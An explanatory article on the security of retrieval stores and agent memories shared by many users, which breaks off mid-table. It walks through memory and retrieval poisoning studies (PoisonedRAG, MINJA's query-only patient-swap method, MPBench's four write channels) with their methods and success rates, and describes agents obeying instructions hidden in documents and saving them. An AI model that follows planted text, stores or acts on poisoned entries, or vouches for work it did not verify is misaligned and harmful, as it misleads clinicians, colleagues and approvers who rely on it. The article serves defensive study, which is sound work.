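# Security of AI retrieval stores that many users and models share and update

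## What is a shared retrieval store, and how do entries get into it?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text to produce more text. The system first searches a collection of text, called the retrieval store, then gives the model the question and the passages it found. This lets the model answer from material outside its training data, such as internal manuals, patient records or last week's project notes.

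A shared retrieval store is one that several users or models can both read and change. The simplest kind of store is instead a single-owner corpus, where one party selects the documents and everyone else only asks questions. A shared store's contributors are the people and models whose words or actions end up in it, and its readers are the people whose answers draw on it. The same person is often both within a minute. Sharing raises security questions because text from one person can shape the answer a stranger gets.

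### From document to answer

*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) divides the process into indexing, which happens before anyone asks a question, and generation, which happens each time someone asks one. During indexing, a program splits every document into chunks, typically of 100 to 1,000 tokens (*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, 2026). A token is a word or a piece of one. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For instance, the model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, used in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), produces 384 numbers per chunk.

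When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it too, and the system scores each chunk by how closely its numbers resemble the question's. A common score is cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows and measures the angle between them:

cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

Here q is the question's embedding, e is the chunk's, q · e is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and ‖q‖ and ‖e‖ are the lengths of the arrows. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system takes the k highest-scoring chunks, a step called top-k retrieval. It then pastes them into the prompt, which is the text the model receives. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a keyword index alongside the embeddings, because word matching finds exact names and numbers better.

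Kim and colleagues give a small example with k = 3. Someone asks a financial system by what percentage revenue rose from 2023 to 2024. The search returns a chunk with revenue of $8 million for 2023, a chunk with $10 million for 2024, and a chunk about the company's headquarters in Zurich. The model correctly answers 25%. The Zurich chunk is irrelevant, but the system included it because it had to return three chunks. The score also doesn't measure whether a chunk is true. If the 2024 chunk had mistakenly listed $12 million, it would still have matched the question well, and the model would probably have answered 50%.

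### A store that grows from use

An index of company policy documents changes when its owner updates it. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) contrasts this with the memory of an AI agent, a model that can also take actions such as running code. The agent itself writes to this memory during normal operation, typically adding one or more entries per interaction. An entry can be a passage, a remembered fact, a summary or a past solution. Automatic storage means that the system saves entries from ordinary interactions without anyone separately deciding to publish them.

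Some designs save raw conversation, while others have a model extract what looks worth keeping. Extraction requires predicting what will still be true later, and the model can get this wrong. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of current designs, gives the example of a user who picks the programming language Python for one prototype. That choice does not establish a lasting preference, but an extraction step may record one.

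GitHub's coding assistant Copilot is a commercial example in which several agents write to a shared store. In one example, its code-review agent finds a rule for naming log files while checking a proposed change (GitHub, 2026). The coding agent later applies the rule in a new service, and the command-line assistant uses it to find the right log for a developer. Each agent both adds to the store and reads from it. Copilot Memory is now on by default for individual Pro and Pro+ subscribers, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). According to GitHub's documentation, facts can even come from proposed changes that the project's maintainers closed without accepting.

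A shared store can perform worse if entries are only added and never replaced or removed. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system in which each user has a separate agent and the agents contribute lessons to a common pool. A model edits the pool by adding, replacing or removing entries. The researchers also tested a version that only added them. On three sets of coding dialogues, it accumulated between 462 and 493 entries, far more than the edited pool, and scored lower on all three (62.7 against 69.3 out of 100 on the first). They attribute this to near-duplicates competing for the five places for entries in the prompt. That seems plausible, but the add-only version also extracted its lessons differently, which could explain part of the gap.

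### Writing, reading and answering

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, reduce all such systems to three operations:

S(t+1) = W(S, u, x, y, a)

z = R(S, u, x)

(y, a) = f(u, x, z)

The symbols stand for the following:

- S is the content of the store at interaction number t, and S(t+1) is its content afterwards.
- u is the user, and x is that user's request.
- R is the read operation, and z is whatever it brings up from the store for this request.
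- f is the agent, which turns the user, the request and z into an answer y and any actions a, such as a database query.
- W is the write operation, which updates the store after the answer.

The system reads from the store, then answers, then writes to the store. The agent sees only z, not all of S, so an entry that the read operation leaves out can't affect that answer. Both R and W include u, so a system can take into account who is asking and who is contributing. The equations don't require this, and a read operation that ignores u returns the same entries no matter who asks.

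Suppose a bicycle-hire firm gives its staff one assistant with one store. Mira, who deals with the insurer, asks: "How many bikes were out of service in March? Leave out repairs that took less than a day." To keep the arithmetic short, let embeddings have two numbers instead of 384, and let Mira's question be (0.8, 0.6). All the arrows have length 1, so the cosine is just the sum of the products. The store holds four entries:

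| Entry | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Database query that counted bikes in repair in February | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Note that the workshop table has one row per repair, not per bike | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Staff holiday rota | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| Telephone number of the tyre supplier | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |

With k = 2, the read operation R returns z, which consists of the February query and the note about the workshop table. The agent f adapts the February query to March, counts each bike once because of the note, and adds a condition that drops repairs under a day. It then runs the query (the action a) and replies "41" (the answer y). Finally, W saves a fifth entry with Mira's question, the new query and the result.

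That entry records Mira's way of counting but not the reason it was right for her, which is that her insurer disregards short repairs. She had no need to type that. Next month Jonas, who plans the daily supply of bikes, asks how many were out of service in April. His question closely resembles Mira's, so her entry will probably rank near the top. Yang and colleagues set out to measure whether an agent then applies a rule like hers to someone like him. Mira did not publish anything, and Jonas cannot tell from the answer alone that she had a part in it.

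### Four forms of shared store

The fifth entry in the example is modelled on a bank of past solutions. The best-studied case is *EHRAgent* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which lets clinicians question hospital databases in plain language. The agent writes code to answer a question and keeps the code that succeeds. For each new question, it looks up the most similar earlier questions and shows the model their solutions as worked examples. The original version measured similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one question into another. The version that Yang and colleagues tested compares embeddings instead and retrieves the top four entries, each containing a question, background knowledge and a solution.

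EHRAgent answered 58.97% of questions correctly with this memory and 51.73% without it on MIMIC-III, a database of patient records. The gain comes from accumulated experience, but Shi and colleagues did not compare shared memory with separate memories, so the result does not show whether sharing memory between users improves accuracy.

Hu and colleagues compared agents that could use other users' experience with agents limited to their own user's, on web-navigation tasks divided among 20 simulated users. Sharing raised the share of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, depending on the model. With one model, the gain shrank as users' own histories covered more of the tasks' websites, from 4.10 points when they covered none to 1.30 when they covered about half and −0.13 when they covered nearly all. The shared version was also more sensitive to the quality of its sources. When the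 researchers replaced human demonstrations with recordings of agents' own attempts, its share of correct steps fell by 5.90 points, compared with 1.53 for the version without sharing. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), which compares memory designs by who shares what, likewise attributes the gain to experience shared across users and agents.

A workspace assistant with a common history is a looser form of shared store. Yang and colleagues used a simulation of Slack, the workplace messaging service, in which one agent manages channels, posts messages and looks things up for a whole team. The full history of everyone's exchanges with the agent stays in view for every later user. R does hardly any ranking here, since it surfaces the common history, but the three operations still apply. The team gains continuity because once somebody has explained what a channel is for, nobody has to explain it again,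 but the explanation also reaches people who never agreed to it.

*LLM Wiki*, published by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in April 2026, proposes a store that a model writes almost entirely by itself. A person collects source documents, which the model may read but never alter. From these the model builds a set of interlinked pages, which it revises whenever a new source arrives; one source may touch 10 to 15 pages. A separate file of instructions sets out the structure and working rules. Karpathy objects that ordinary RAG makes the model piece the same knowledge together again for every question, whereas a wiki keeps the synthesis. Good answers are also added as new pages, so both questions and documents can change the store.

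Karpathy presents the idea mainly as a personal knowledge base, and he prefers to add sources one at a time and check the updates. But he also lists a company wiki that draws on Slack threads, meeting transcripts and customer calls, "possibly" with people reviewing the changes. Anyone who speaks in a transcribed meeting would then be a contributor. One commenter on his page reports a collection of about 7,500 notes that scripts update on a schedule from live systems, and a person is unlikely to read every change at that volume.

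Organisations can also pool passages. In *CoRAG*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2025) imagine competing firms that keep their customer data private but build a joint store of market research. In their experiment, eight clients, each with a few question-answer pairs of its own, jointly trained a search-and-answer model using a shared store that held all of Wikipedia. Compared with each client training alone with an equal share of Wikipedia, collaboration improved the exact-match score (the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer) by 10.5% when clients had 64 pairs each and by 33.8% when they had 16. Clients with less data of their own gained more, much as in the web-navigation tests. The improvement can't be attributed to the store alone, because the collaborating clients also trained their model together. The joint store was used only for training; at test time each client searched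 its own store.

CoRAG also found that some passages lower a model's score. Muhamed and colleagues sorted passages with a keyword search. Relevant passages ranked in the top five and contained the answer. "Hard negatives", which resemble the question but are little use for answering it, ranked from 6th to 50th, and everything else counted as irrelevant. A model that trained alone on relevant passages scored 29.1. Adding irrelevant passages raised the score to 32.7, which surprised the researchers, while adding hard negatives lowered it to 25.8. The researchers conclude that a client with good passages of its own gains less from pooling and takes on the hard negatives of the other seven clients. All eight clients had the same kind of data, and none was trying to cause harm.

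### Integrity and confidentiality

All of these stores need to protect the integrity of their content, meaning that it is correct, unaltered and fit for a model's use, and its confidentiality, meaning that only those permitted can see it. The security organisation OWASP groups threats to both under "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. As Sharma explains, the heading covers poisoning, in which someone places entries in a store to change what models later say or do, and inversion, in which someone reconstructs the original text from its embedding. Poisoning threatens integrity, and inversion threatens confidentiality.

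Copilot protects confidentiality and integrity with different mechanisms. For confidentiality, it sorts entries by audience. A user's preferences are visible only to that user, while facts about a repository (a project's collection of code) are visible to all its contributors (GitHub, 2026). For integrity, it checks a stored fact against the current code before relying on it, and it deletes entries that go unused for 28 days. Neither mechanism replaces the other, because an entry can be false even when only the right people can read it, or accurate but open to the wrong colleague.

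The integrity check works because a fact about code can be checked against the code. Mira's entry is harder to check. Her database query runs, 41 is the correct count for the insurer, and Jonas is allowed to see it. But he can't tell from the workshop table whether short repairs should count for his purpose.

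## Why is a shared store harder to secure than a corpus with one owner?

The bicycle-hire firm's storage was automatic, so Mira's way of counting reached Jonas without anyone having to ask why short repairs didn't count. If the firm had instead kept a handbook of approved database queries that only its operations manager could edit, her method would have reached him only if the manager had copied it in, and the manager would probably have asked that question.

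A shared store is harder to secure because more parties can write to it, each entry can reach more readers, and entries remain in use after the session that produced them ends. The store is useful because it saves what users do, but this also lets bad entries in.

### More ways in, and longer effects

A shared store can have more contributors than a staff list shows, because an agent may also save things it has read. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) counts any material that can influence what an agent stores as part of the attack surface, including a web page the agent visits during ordinary work. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an attacker with no access to the memory hides instructions in the formatting of a shared document, which a user then opens. Days later, an unrelated conversation triggers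 the instructions, the assistant writes the attacker's text into its memory, and the attacker starts to receive updates to the user's schedule.

A bad entry in a personal memory mainly affects its owner. In a shared store, anyone who asks a similar enough question can receive the bad entry, so one user's interactions can affect every later user, as Sharma points out. Several models may also use the same entry. For instance, a false fact in Copilot's memory could mislead every agent that uses it.

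Microsoft notes that an attacker must succeed in a single prompt if the model has no memory. If the model has memory, the attacker can plant something and wait, or shift the store's contents a little at a time. According to Lin and colleagues, a cluster of slightly biased entries may change an agent's behaviour long before any single entry looks bad enough to trigger a filter.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a vulnerability that Cisco researchers found in the coding agent Claude Code. If a developer copied a code project and let the agent install its missing packages, hostile instructions could enter the agent's persistent memory. They would then influence its work in other projects, even after a reboot. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model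 trusts highly. The flaw involved one developer's own memory, so it is evidence that hostile instructions can persist, but not that they can spread between users.

Restricting who can write would help with all of this, but a shared store would lose more from the restriction than a corpus with one owner would. Staff can still consult the handbook after the operations manager locks it, but if the firm locked its shared store, the assistant would stop learning from staff. Sharma describes this as a fundamental tension, since an agent accumulates useful context by the same path that an attacker uses. He adds that the usual security practice of separating data from instructions doesn't apply to agent memory, because retrieved entries act as examples that shape what the model does. His claim seems too strong for an entry like the tyre supplier's telephone number, but it fits EHRAgent, whose entries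 are solutions for the model to adapt.

Letting users write to a store while it is in use also undermines defences designed for fixed collections. Sharma examines two of them, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, which offer mathematical guarantees about answers when only a limited number of the retrieved passages are bad. Both assume that indexing is complete before questions begin, that the attacker tampers with the collection from outside, and that the number of bad passages retrieved is known in advance. In an agent's memory, new entries arrive between questions, attackers save entries the same way as everyone else, and the number of bad entries depends on how persistent the attackers are. Assuming a known number of bad passages is optimistic for a single owner too, but an owner who approves every document can at least limit how many get in.

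### How OWASP classifies the risk

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, published in December 2025, lists Memory & Context Poisoning as its sixth entry, ASI06 (OWASP, 2025). In the post that launched the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) say that such poisoning changes behaviour long after the initial interaction, and they cite an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini as an example.

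*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's chair, defines ASI06 more fully as attackers poisoning retrieval stores, memory or context windows (the text in front of a model at one time) to plant false knowledge, bias an agent's reasoning or trigger risky behaviour across sessions or agents. A shared retrieval store therefore falls under ASI06 even if its maker doesn't call it memory. Mira's entry does not, because the definition requires an attacker. Cascading Failures, another item on the list, comes closer because it includes single faults that spread through connected agents.

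Sotiropoulos also suggests that problems of this kind may become more common because developers increasingly adapt agents through memory instead of retraining them, which moves some of the risks of training from a controlled process into live use.

OWASP has a separate list for language-model applications, and its 2026 edition still includes vector and embedding weaknesses, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues attack techniques, has a parallel entry called *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, which distinguishes adding instructions or preferences to an agent's memory from manipulating earlier messages in a conversation. These classifications show that security specialists take the risk seriously, but they don't measure how often it leads to harm.

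### What 200 contributors do to the odds

Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly exposure can grow. Suppose that, over some period, each of 200 contributors has a 0.5% chance of falling under an attacker's control, independently of the others. Each then has a 0.995 chance of staying safe, and the chance that all 200 stay safe is 0.995^200, or about 0.37. The chance that an attacker controls at least one of them is therefore:

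1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63

That is 63%, compared with 0.5% for a single owner at the same individual risk.

If all 200 people also read from the store, each contributor can affect 199 others, which gives 200 × 199 = 39,800 contributor-to-reader paths. If only one of the 200 could write, there would be 199 paths. Dividing everyone into ten isolated groups of 20 would give 10 × 20 × 19 = 3,800 paths, about 90% fewer than in the shared store.

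Isolating groups of 20 from one another doesn't change the 63% chance that an attacker compromises at least one of the 200 people. But the chance that an attacker controls someone in any particular group is only 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%, and one compromised account reaches 19 colleagues instead of 199. Each group also learns only from its own members, so it could lose some of the gains that Hu and colleagues measured.

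Colleagues who share a store often use the same login system and receive the same fraudulent emails, so their risks are correlated. If each person's risk stays the same, this correlation makes it less likely that at least one account is compromised but more likely that many are compromised together. Individual risks also differ. An attacker has good reason to target a person who controls the whole corpus, and that person's account may allow changes to every document, whereas an ordinary contributor's account may only allow new entries.

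Even with a path, an entry does harm only if a reader asks a question that retrieves it and the model relies on it, so 63% is not the probability of a wrong answer. On the other hand, the calculation omits outsiders whose documents the agent reads, models that write to the store, and honest contributors like Mira whose entries mislead someone else.

### Five trust boundaries

Checks belong at trust boundaries, the points where information passes between parties who should not fully trust each other. A shared store has five: contributor to store, store to model, one user's context to another's, model to store, and store to reader. A single owner can check all five, though a careless one may not.

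An owner can ask who wrote a submitted document, whether it is correct and whether it belongs in the store. Automatic storage saves an entry because an interaction took place, without anyone deciding that other people should rely on it. Lin and colleagues propose write authorization, which requires every entry to have an authenticated source with permission to write it. Microsoft likewise recommends establishing the user's intent and the entry's origin before saving, but notes that writes usually happen apart from the user's interaction with the system, which complicates human review. These measures would stop some attackers, but Mira, a real employee with permission to use the assistant, would pass them easily.

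Before a retrieved passage reaches the model, the owner can check whether it is current and whether the model should treat it as background information or as an instruction. Automatic storage skips this check, so unreviewed text can enter the prompt with the same standing as approved material. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes anything written to an agent's memory as a privileged input that the agent later reads back. The similarity score used for retrieval can't replace the check because it doesn't measure truth. Microsoft recommends checking retrieved entries again for relevance, freshness and tampering before the model uses them.

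A rule may be right for one user but not another, so moving it between their contexts requires a different check. An owner preparing a handbook can remove local conventions or label them, for example "for insurance reports only". Automatic storage adds no such label, so Jonas's agent can't determine where Mira's rule applies.

Access permissions address a related problem. Lin and colleagues define principal-scoped retrieval, where a principal is a person or agent with its own access rights, by the condition:

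R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)}

Here q is the query, π is the principal making it, M is the content of the store, and scope(m) is the set of principals who may currently see entry m. The condition requires that π be allowed to see every entry the read operation R returns. Microsoft advises enforcing such limits with deterministic software outside the model, because prompt instructions are not a reliable barrier. This enforcement could keep payroll notes from Jonas, but not Mira's query, because he is allowed to see it.

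When a model writes to a store, a single owner can compare its summary with the source documents before accepting it. Karpathy's wiki depends especially heavily on this check, because a model writes almost all of its pages. If summaries are stored automatically, any errors are stored too, and later models may retrieve them as established records. Lin and colleagues warn that summarising can turn a user's tentative remark into an apparent fact. They cite PASB, a test in which a user makes a claim in one session and researchers question the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had, and editing those notes reduced the agents' reliance on it.

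People who read an answer usually don't see the entries behind it. A single owner can check that answers cite approved documents and can name someone responsible for correcting them. Automatic storage adds entries that nobody has agreed to take responsibility for, so a reader may not be able to tell company policy from a colleague's saved query. Sotiropoulos describes an assistant that says a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, when a poisoned memory entry has influenced that verification. Human approval doesn't stop the fraudulent payment because the finance employee who approves it relies on the assistant's explanation.

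### Web indexes and extra reviewers

A single owner who indexes the web also admits text from strangers, which is a good reason not to treat ownership itself as protection. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone who can add even a few documents to an open or crowd-sourced knowledge base can influence a model's answers. A company handbook is safer because its manager selects the contents, and an owner who indexes every available page gives up much of that advantage.

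Even so, an ordinary web index does not save its users' conversations, so Mira's question and the model's answer would not automatically become sources for Jonas. The owner can also remove a suspicious website or rebuild the index without losing anything that users have taught the system. An agent that browses the web and saves what it finds has both sources of risk. Lin and colleagues describe an attack on such agents, called eTAMP, in which the attacker manipulates a page the agent visits and never interacts with the agent directly.

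More participants can also mean more reviewers, and 200 people may well notice mistakes that one owner would miss. But when storage is automatic, people contribute without reviewing what others add. Jonas can't object to Mira's query if he sees only a number. The store also needs a sound way to combine reviews, since fake accounts can distort a vote.

Reviewing every entry may be manageable if contributors share the work. If each of the 200 contributors added five entries a day and each entry took one minute to review, the reviews would take nearly 17 hours a day. That is too much for a single owner, but it is only five minutes per person when shared equally. Knowing what to look for is harder, since a colleague who checked only that Mira's query worked would approve it.

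## How can an ordinary user plant an entry that changes other people's answers?

Mira misled Jonas by accident, but a colleague could do it deliberately through the same automatic storage, without breaking into the database.

### Two conditions for a planted entry

Like any other entry, a planted one matters only if the system retrieves it for the target question and the model then follows it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. For a target question Q, a false answer R and a planted text P, they amount to:

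P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ)

LLM(Q, P) = R

Here D is the original store, Γ is the set of planted texts, and E returns the k entries that best match Q. LLM(Q, P) is the model's answer when P is the only passage in its prompt. The prompt usually contains other passages too, so a text that produces the intended answer alone will probably still work alongside them, but it isn't certain to. In a workspace assistant that includes everyone's history in the prompt, a planted instruction meets the retrieval condition automatically.

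The two conditions, that the system retrieves the text and that the text leads the model to the false answer, can conflict. A text that merely repeats the question matches it closely but gives the model no false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one that resembles the question and one that supports the false answer. They also tested each part alone on Natural Questions, a set of questions with a store of Wikipedia passages. Texts that only repeated the question almost always reached the model, but the attack succeeded for only 3% of questions. When the texts contained only the false claims, the system retrieved about half of them and the attack succeeded for 69% of questions. With both parts, it succeeded for 97%.

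The added part was unnecessary on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require facts from several passages. The false claims alone matched well enough to succeed every time. An attacker may therefore only need to write something false on the right subject, which people also do by mistake.

### Why a large store gives little protection

Top-k retrieval returns only the k entries that score highest for a question, so the share of the store that an attacker controls matters very little. Suppose k = 5 and the best honest entries score 0.88, 0.86, 0.83, 0.80 and 0.78. An attacker adds three that score 0.90, 0.87 and 0.85. The system now retrieves the entries at 0.90, 0.88, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.85, three of which are the attacker's. Adding a million entries on unrelated topics would make the attacker's share of the store tiny, but the same five would be retrieved as long as the new entries all scored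 below 0.85.

PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2025, was an early large-scale test of this kind of attack. They used three stores of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, with 100 target questions for each. For every question, they had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer, then planted five short texts supporting it. The attacker could not read the store or query the model that answered, and in the basic version knew nothing about the retriever, the part of the system that finds matching texts.

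With k = 5 and Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of questions on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO, a collection of web documents. Without the attack, it answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly. Attackers with access to the retriever's internal parameters did not consistently do better. A larger store gave little protection. With 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions, depending on the question set.

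These figures count an answer as a success if it contains the false answer anywhere, which slightly overstates the success rate. When the researchers read GPT-4's answers on Natural Questions, the rate was 92% instead of 97%. The attacker had to choose each question in advance but did not need to know its exact wording. After GPT-4 rephrased the questions, the rates on the three sets were still 87%, 93% and 79%. The attack succeeded less often against an agent that could search repeatedly before answering, at 72%, 58% and 52%.

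Planted texts can change an answer even when they are a minority of the retrieved passages. In Zou and colleagues' tests of PoisonedRAG, as Mohanty and colleagues recount, the attack still worked for 41% of questions when 50 passages were retrieved, at most five of them planted. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber those containing the correct answer. This fits Zou and colleagues' finding that success fell once more passages were retrieved than had been planted. It could also be consistent with the 41% result, since perhaps few of the other passages contained the correct answer.

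Mohanty and colleagues found something similar in their own system, which re-ranks passages and puts each question to three models. Attacks succeeded on 13% of questions when one passage in five was poisoned, and on 42% when two were. Having three poisoned passages in five therefore illustrates the danger well, but two are enough to make the system unsafe. They also reran the original PoisonedRAG texts against an undefended system and measured a 79% success rate on Natural Questions, compared with the original 97%, a gap they attribute to their different retriever and answering models.

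Later attacks need only one text. CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, presents the false answer as a recent update to an older record. Mohanty and colleagues cite published success rates of 86% to 98% on the same three datasets. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tests a passage of at most 100 words that names the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it. Earlier attacks tended to avoid naming the correct answer, presumably because doing so might make the model more likely to give the answer it had learned in training.

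Zhurekbay and colleagues tested their method and four published single-text attacks on eight models. Their method had the highest success rate on all three datasets with the small model Mistral-7B, but other attacks did better with some of the other models. A success rate measured on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate on another. When several models use the same store, an entry that fails to change one model's answers may still change another's.

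### Leading an agent to save a false record

All these attacks assume that the attacker can add text to the store directly, which is realistic for a public wiki or a shared folder. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked whether someone who can only type questions and read answers could get an agent to save a false record in its own memory.

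In MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, the attacker has only the powers of a regular user and can't edit the memory directly or alter anyone else's questions. The one important assumption is that all users share a memory, as EHRAgent's users do in the paper's tests. Dong and colleagues argue that separate memories wouldn't stop an attacker who hijacked the victim's account. That is true, but hijacking an account is much harder than asking a few questions.

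In the medical example, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a false explanation of why the answer must come from B's record. The agent repeats the explanation in its own reasoning, looks up B, and saves the question with that reasoning. The attacker then asks similar questions, including less of the explanation each time. The agent keeps making the switch because it retrieves the earlier saved entries as worked examples.

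Eventually the store contains records in which a normal-looking question about patient A leads to patient B. When a clinician later asks about A, the question closely matches those records, so the retrieval condition holds. The saved reasoning then shows the model how to reach the wrong patient, which helps meet the generation condition. Some agents save a record only if the user approves the result, but in this attack the attacker is the user who approves it.

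Dong and colleagues tested EHRAgent on two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. They also tested RAP, an agent that shops on a simulated website called Webshop, and a question-answering agent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. The attacker swapped patients on MIMIC-III, medications on eICU and products on Webshop. On MMLU, the attacker aimed to change which letter the agent chose. Each row of the table averages the results for nine such targets.

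| Agent and model | Task | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | MIMIC-III | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | eICU | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, GPT-4 | Webshop | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, GPT-4o | Webshop | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, GPT-4 | MMLU | 100.0% | 68.9% |
| Question answering, GPT-4o | MMLU | 100.0% | 68.9% |

On average, the agent produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's questions (the injection success rate), and that reasoning appeared in its answers to 76.8% of later test questions about the target (the attack success rate). Getting the agent to produce a false record was easier than getting it to use one, and the attack success rate also varied much more. Performance on unrelated questions fell by ten percentage points on MMLU but by less than two in the hospital and shopping tests, where other users would have had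 little reason to suspect anything.

The set-up favoured the attacker in some ways. EHRAgent started with four honest records and the other agents with none. In the hospital and shopping tests, 15 attack questions were mixed with 50 ordinary ones, so the attacker asked nearly a quarter of all questions, not counting the shortened repetitions. One person would rarely ask such a large share of the questions put to an office assistant with 200 users.

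The researchers varied the number of ordinary questions, using three targets per dataset. As the number rose from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU and from 98.9% to 97.8% for GPT-4o on Webshop. They suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar from patient to patient, so honest records about other patients can be retrieved instead of the planted ones. On the other two datasets, adding unrelated records provided almost no protection, much like the million extra entries in the earlier example.

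### When correct entries are already in the store

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested MINJA under less favourable conditions in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They used a health-record agent, one pair of patients and 50 variants of the false explanation. The agent ran on either GPT-4o-mini or the small open model Llama-3.1-8B and retrieved three records by edit distance instead of embeddings.

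With an empty memory and two attack questions, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama. When the agent started with six correct records, two of them about the target patient, success fell to about 7% with GPT-4o-mini and to zero with Llama. Raising the number of attack questions from two to four made little difference. A likely reason is that the correct records about the patient resembled the test question more closely than the planted ones did, so they could fill two of the three places for retrieved records.

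Retrieving more records brought some of the danger back:

| Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 38% | 27% |

If each trial started afresh, the store held only ten records, six initial and four planted. Retrieving ten records would then have given the model the whole store, so the planted records would have been retrieved whatever their content. The model still followed the false records in well under half the trials. Correct examples seem to have helped by taking up places among the retrieved records and by giving the model a better pattern to follow.

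Injection success also changed, but the figures are hard to interpret. When correct records were present and the system retrieved three records, injection success was about 27% for GPT-4o-mini and nearly 100% for Llama. Sunil and colleagues attribute the fall for GPT-4o-mini to the system retrieving the false records less often, but for Llama they describe injection as the agent accepting the false record. Neither account quite matches what Dong and colleagues measured, so the two studies' injection rates aren't directly comparable.

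Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records, but their experiment shows only that two correct records about the same patient helped a great deal against it. The eICU results suggest that records about other patients do not have the same effect. A patient admitted yesterday may have no correct records in the agent's memory, however many it holds about everyone else. Sunil and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who asked two to four questions, while Dong and colleagues' attacker asked 15 and repeated each one in shortened forms.

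The two studies suggest that MINJA is a serious threat to new or sparsely used parts of a shared store, but is less reliable where the store already holds good answers to similar questions. Neither study's setup was close to a busy system with hundreds of users.

### Four ways into an agent's memory

Attackers can also work through the material an agent reads. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied attackers who place text in web pages, emails, documents or the output of tools. They distinguish four channels through which an agent writes to long-term memory:

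- An explicit instruction tells the agent to save something, such as the workshop's new opening hours. The model may obey such an instruction even when it comes from a web page instead of the user.
- A standing rule in the system prompt tells the agent to save useful information. The model decides what qualifies, so a false statement can get in by looking relevant.
- The agent condenses a long conversation into a summary when it runs out of room or the session ends. A claim that appears repeatedly may look important enough to keep.
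- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure. If the task included a harmful step, that step can become part of the procedure.

The fourth channel can make an error worse over time. Some agents revise their procedures after each use and treat every step that ran without an error message as sound. Later steps may then depend on a harmful one. The bicycle-hire firm would have a similar problem if it saved Mira's query as the standard way to count bikes and then based its monthly reports on it.

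To measure these attacks, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases covering tasks such as web browsing, email and running code. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They counted an attack as successful if the false content reached memory. When it did, they opened a new session and checked separately whether the content influenced the agent's response.

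| How the false content gets in | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used if saved | HERMES: saved | HERMES: used if saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to save it | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Instruction triggered by a user's likely reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repetition before a summary | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False statement presented as a fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
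| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Harmful step in a saved procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

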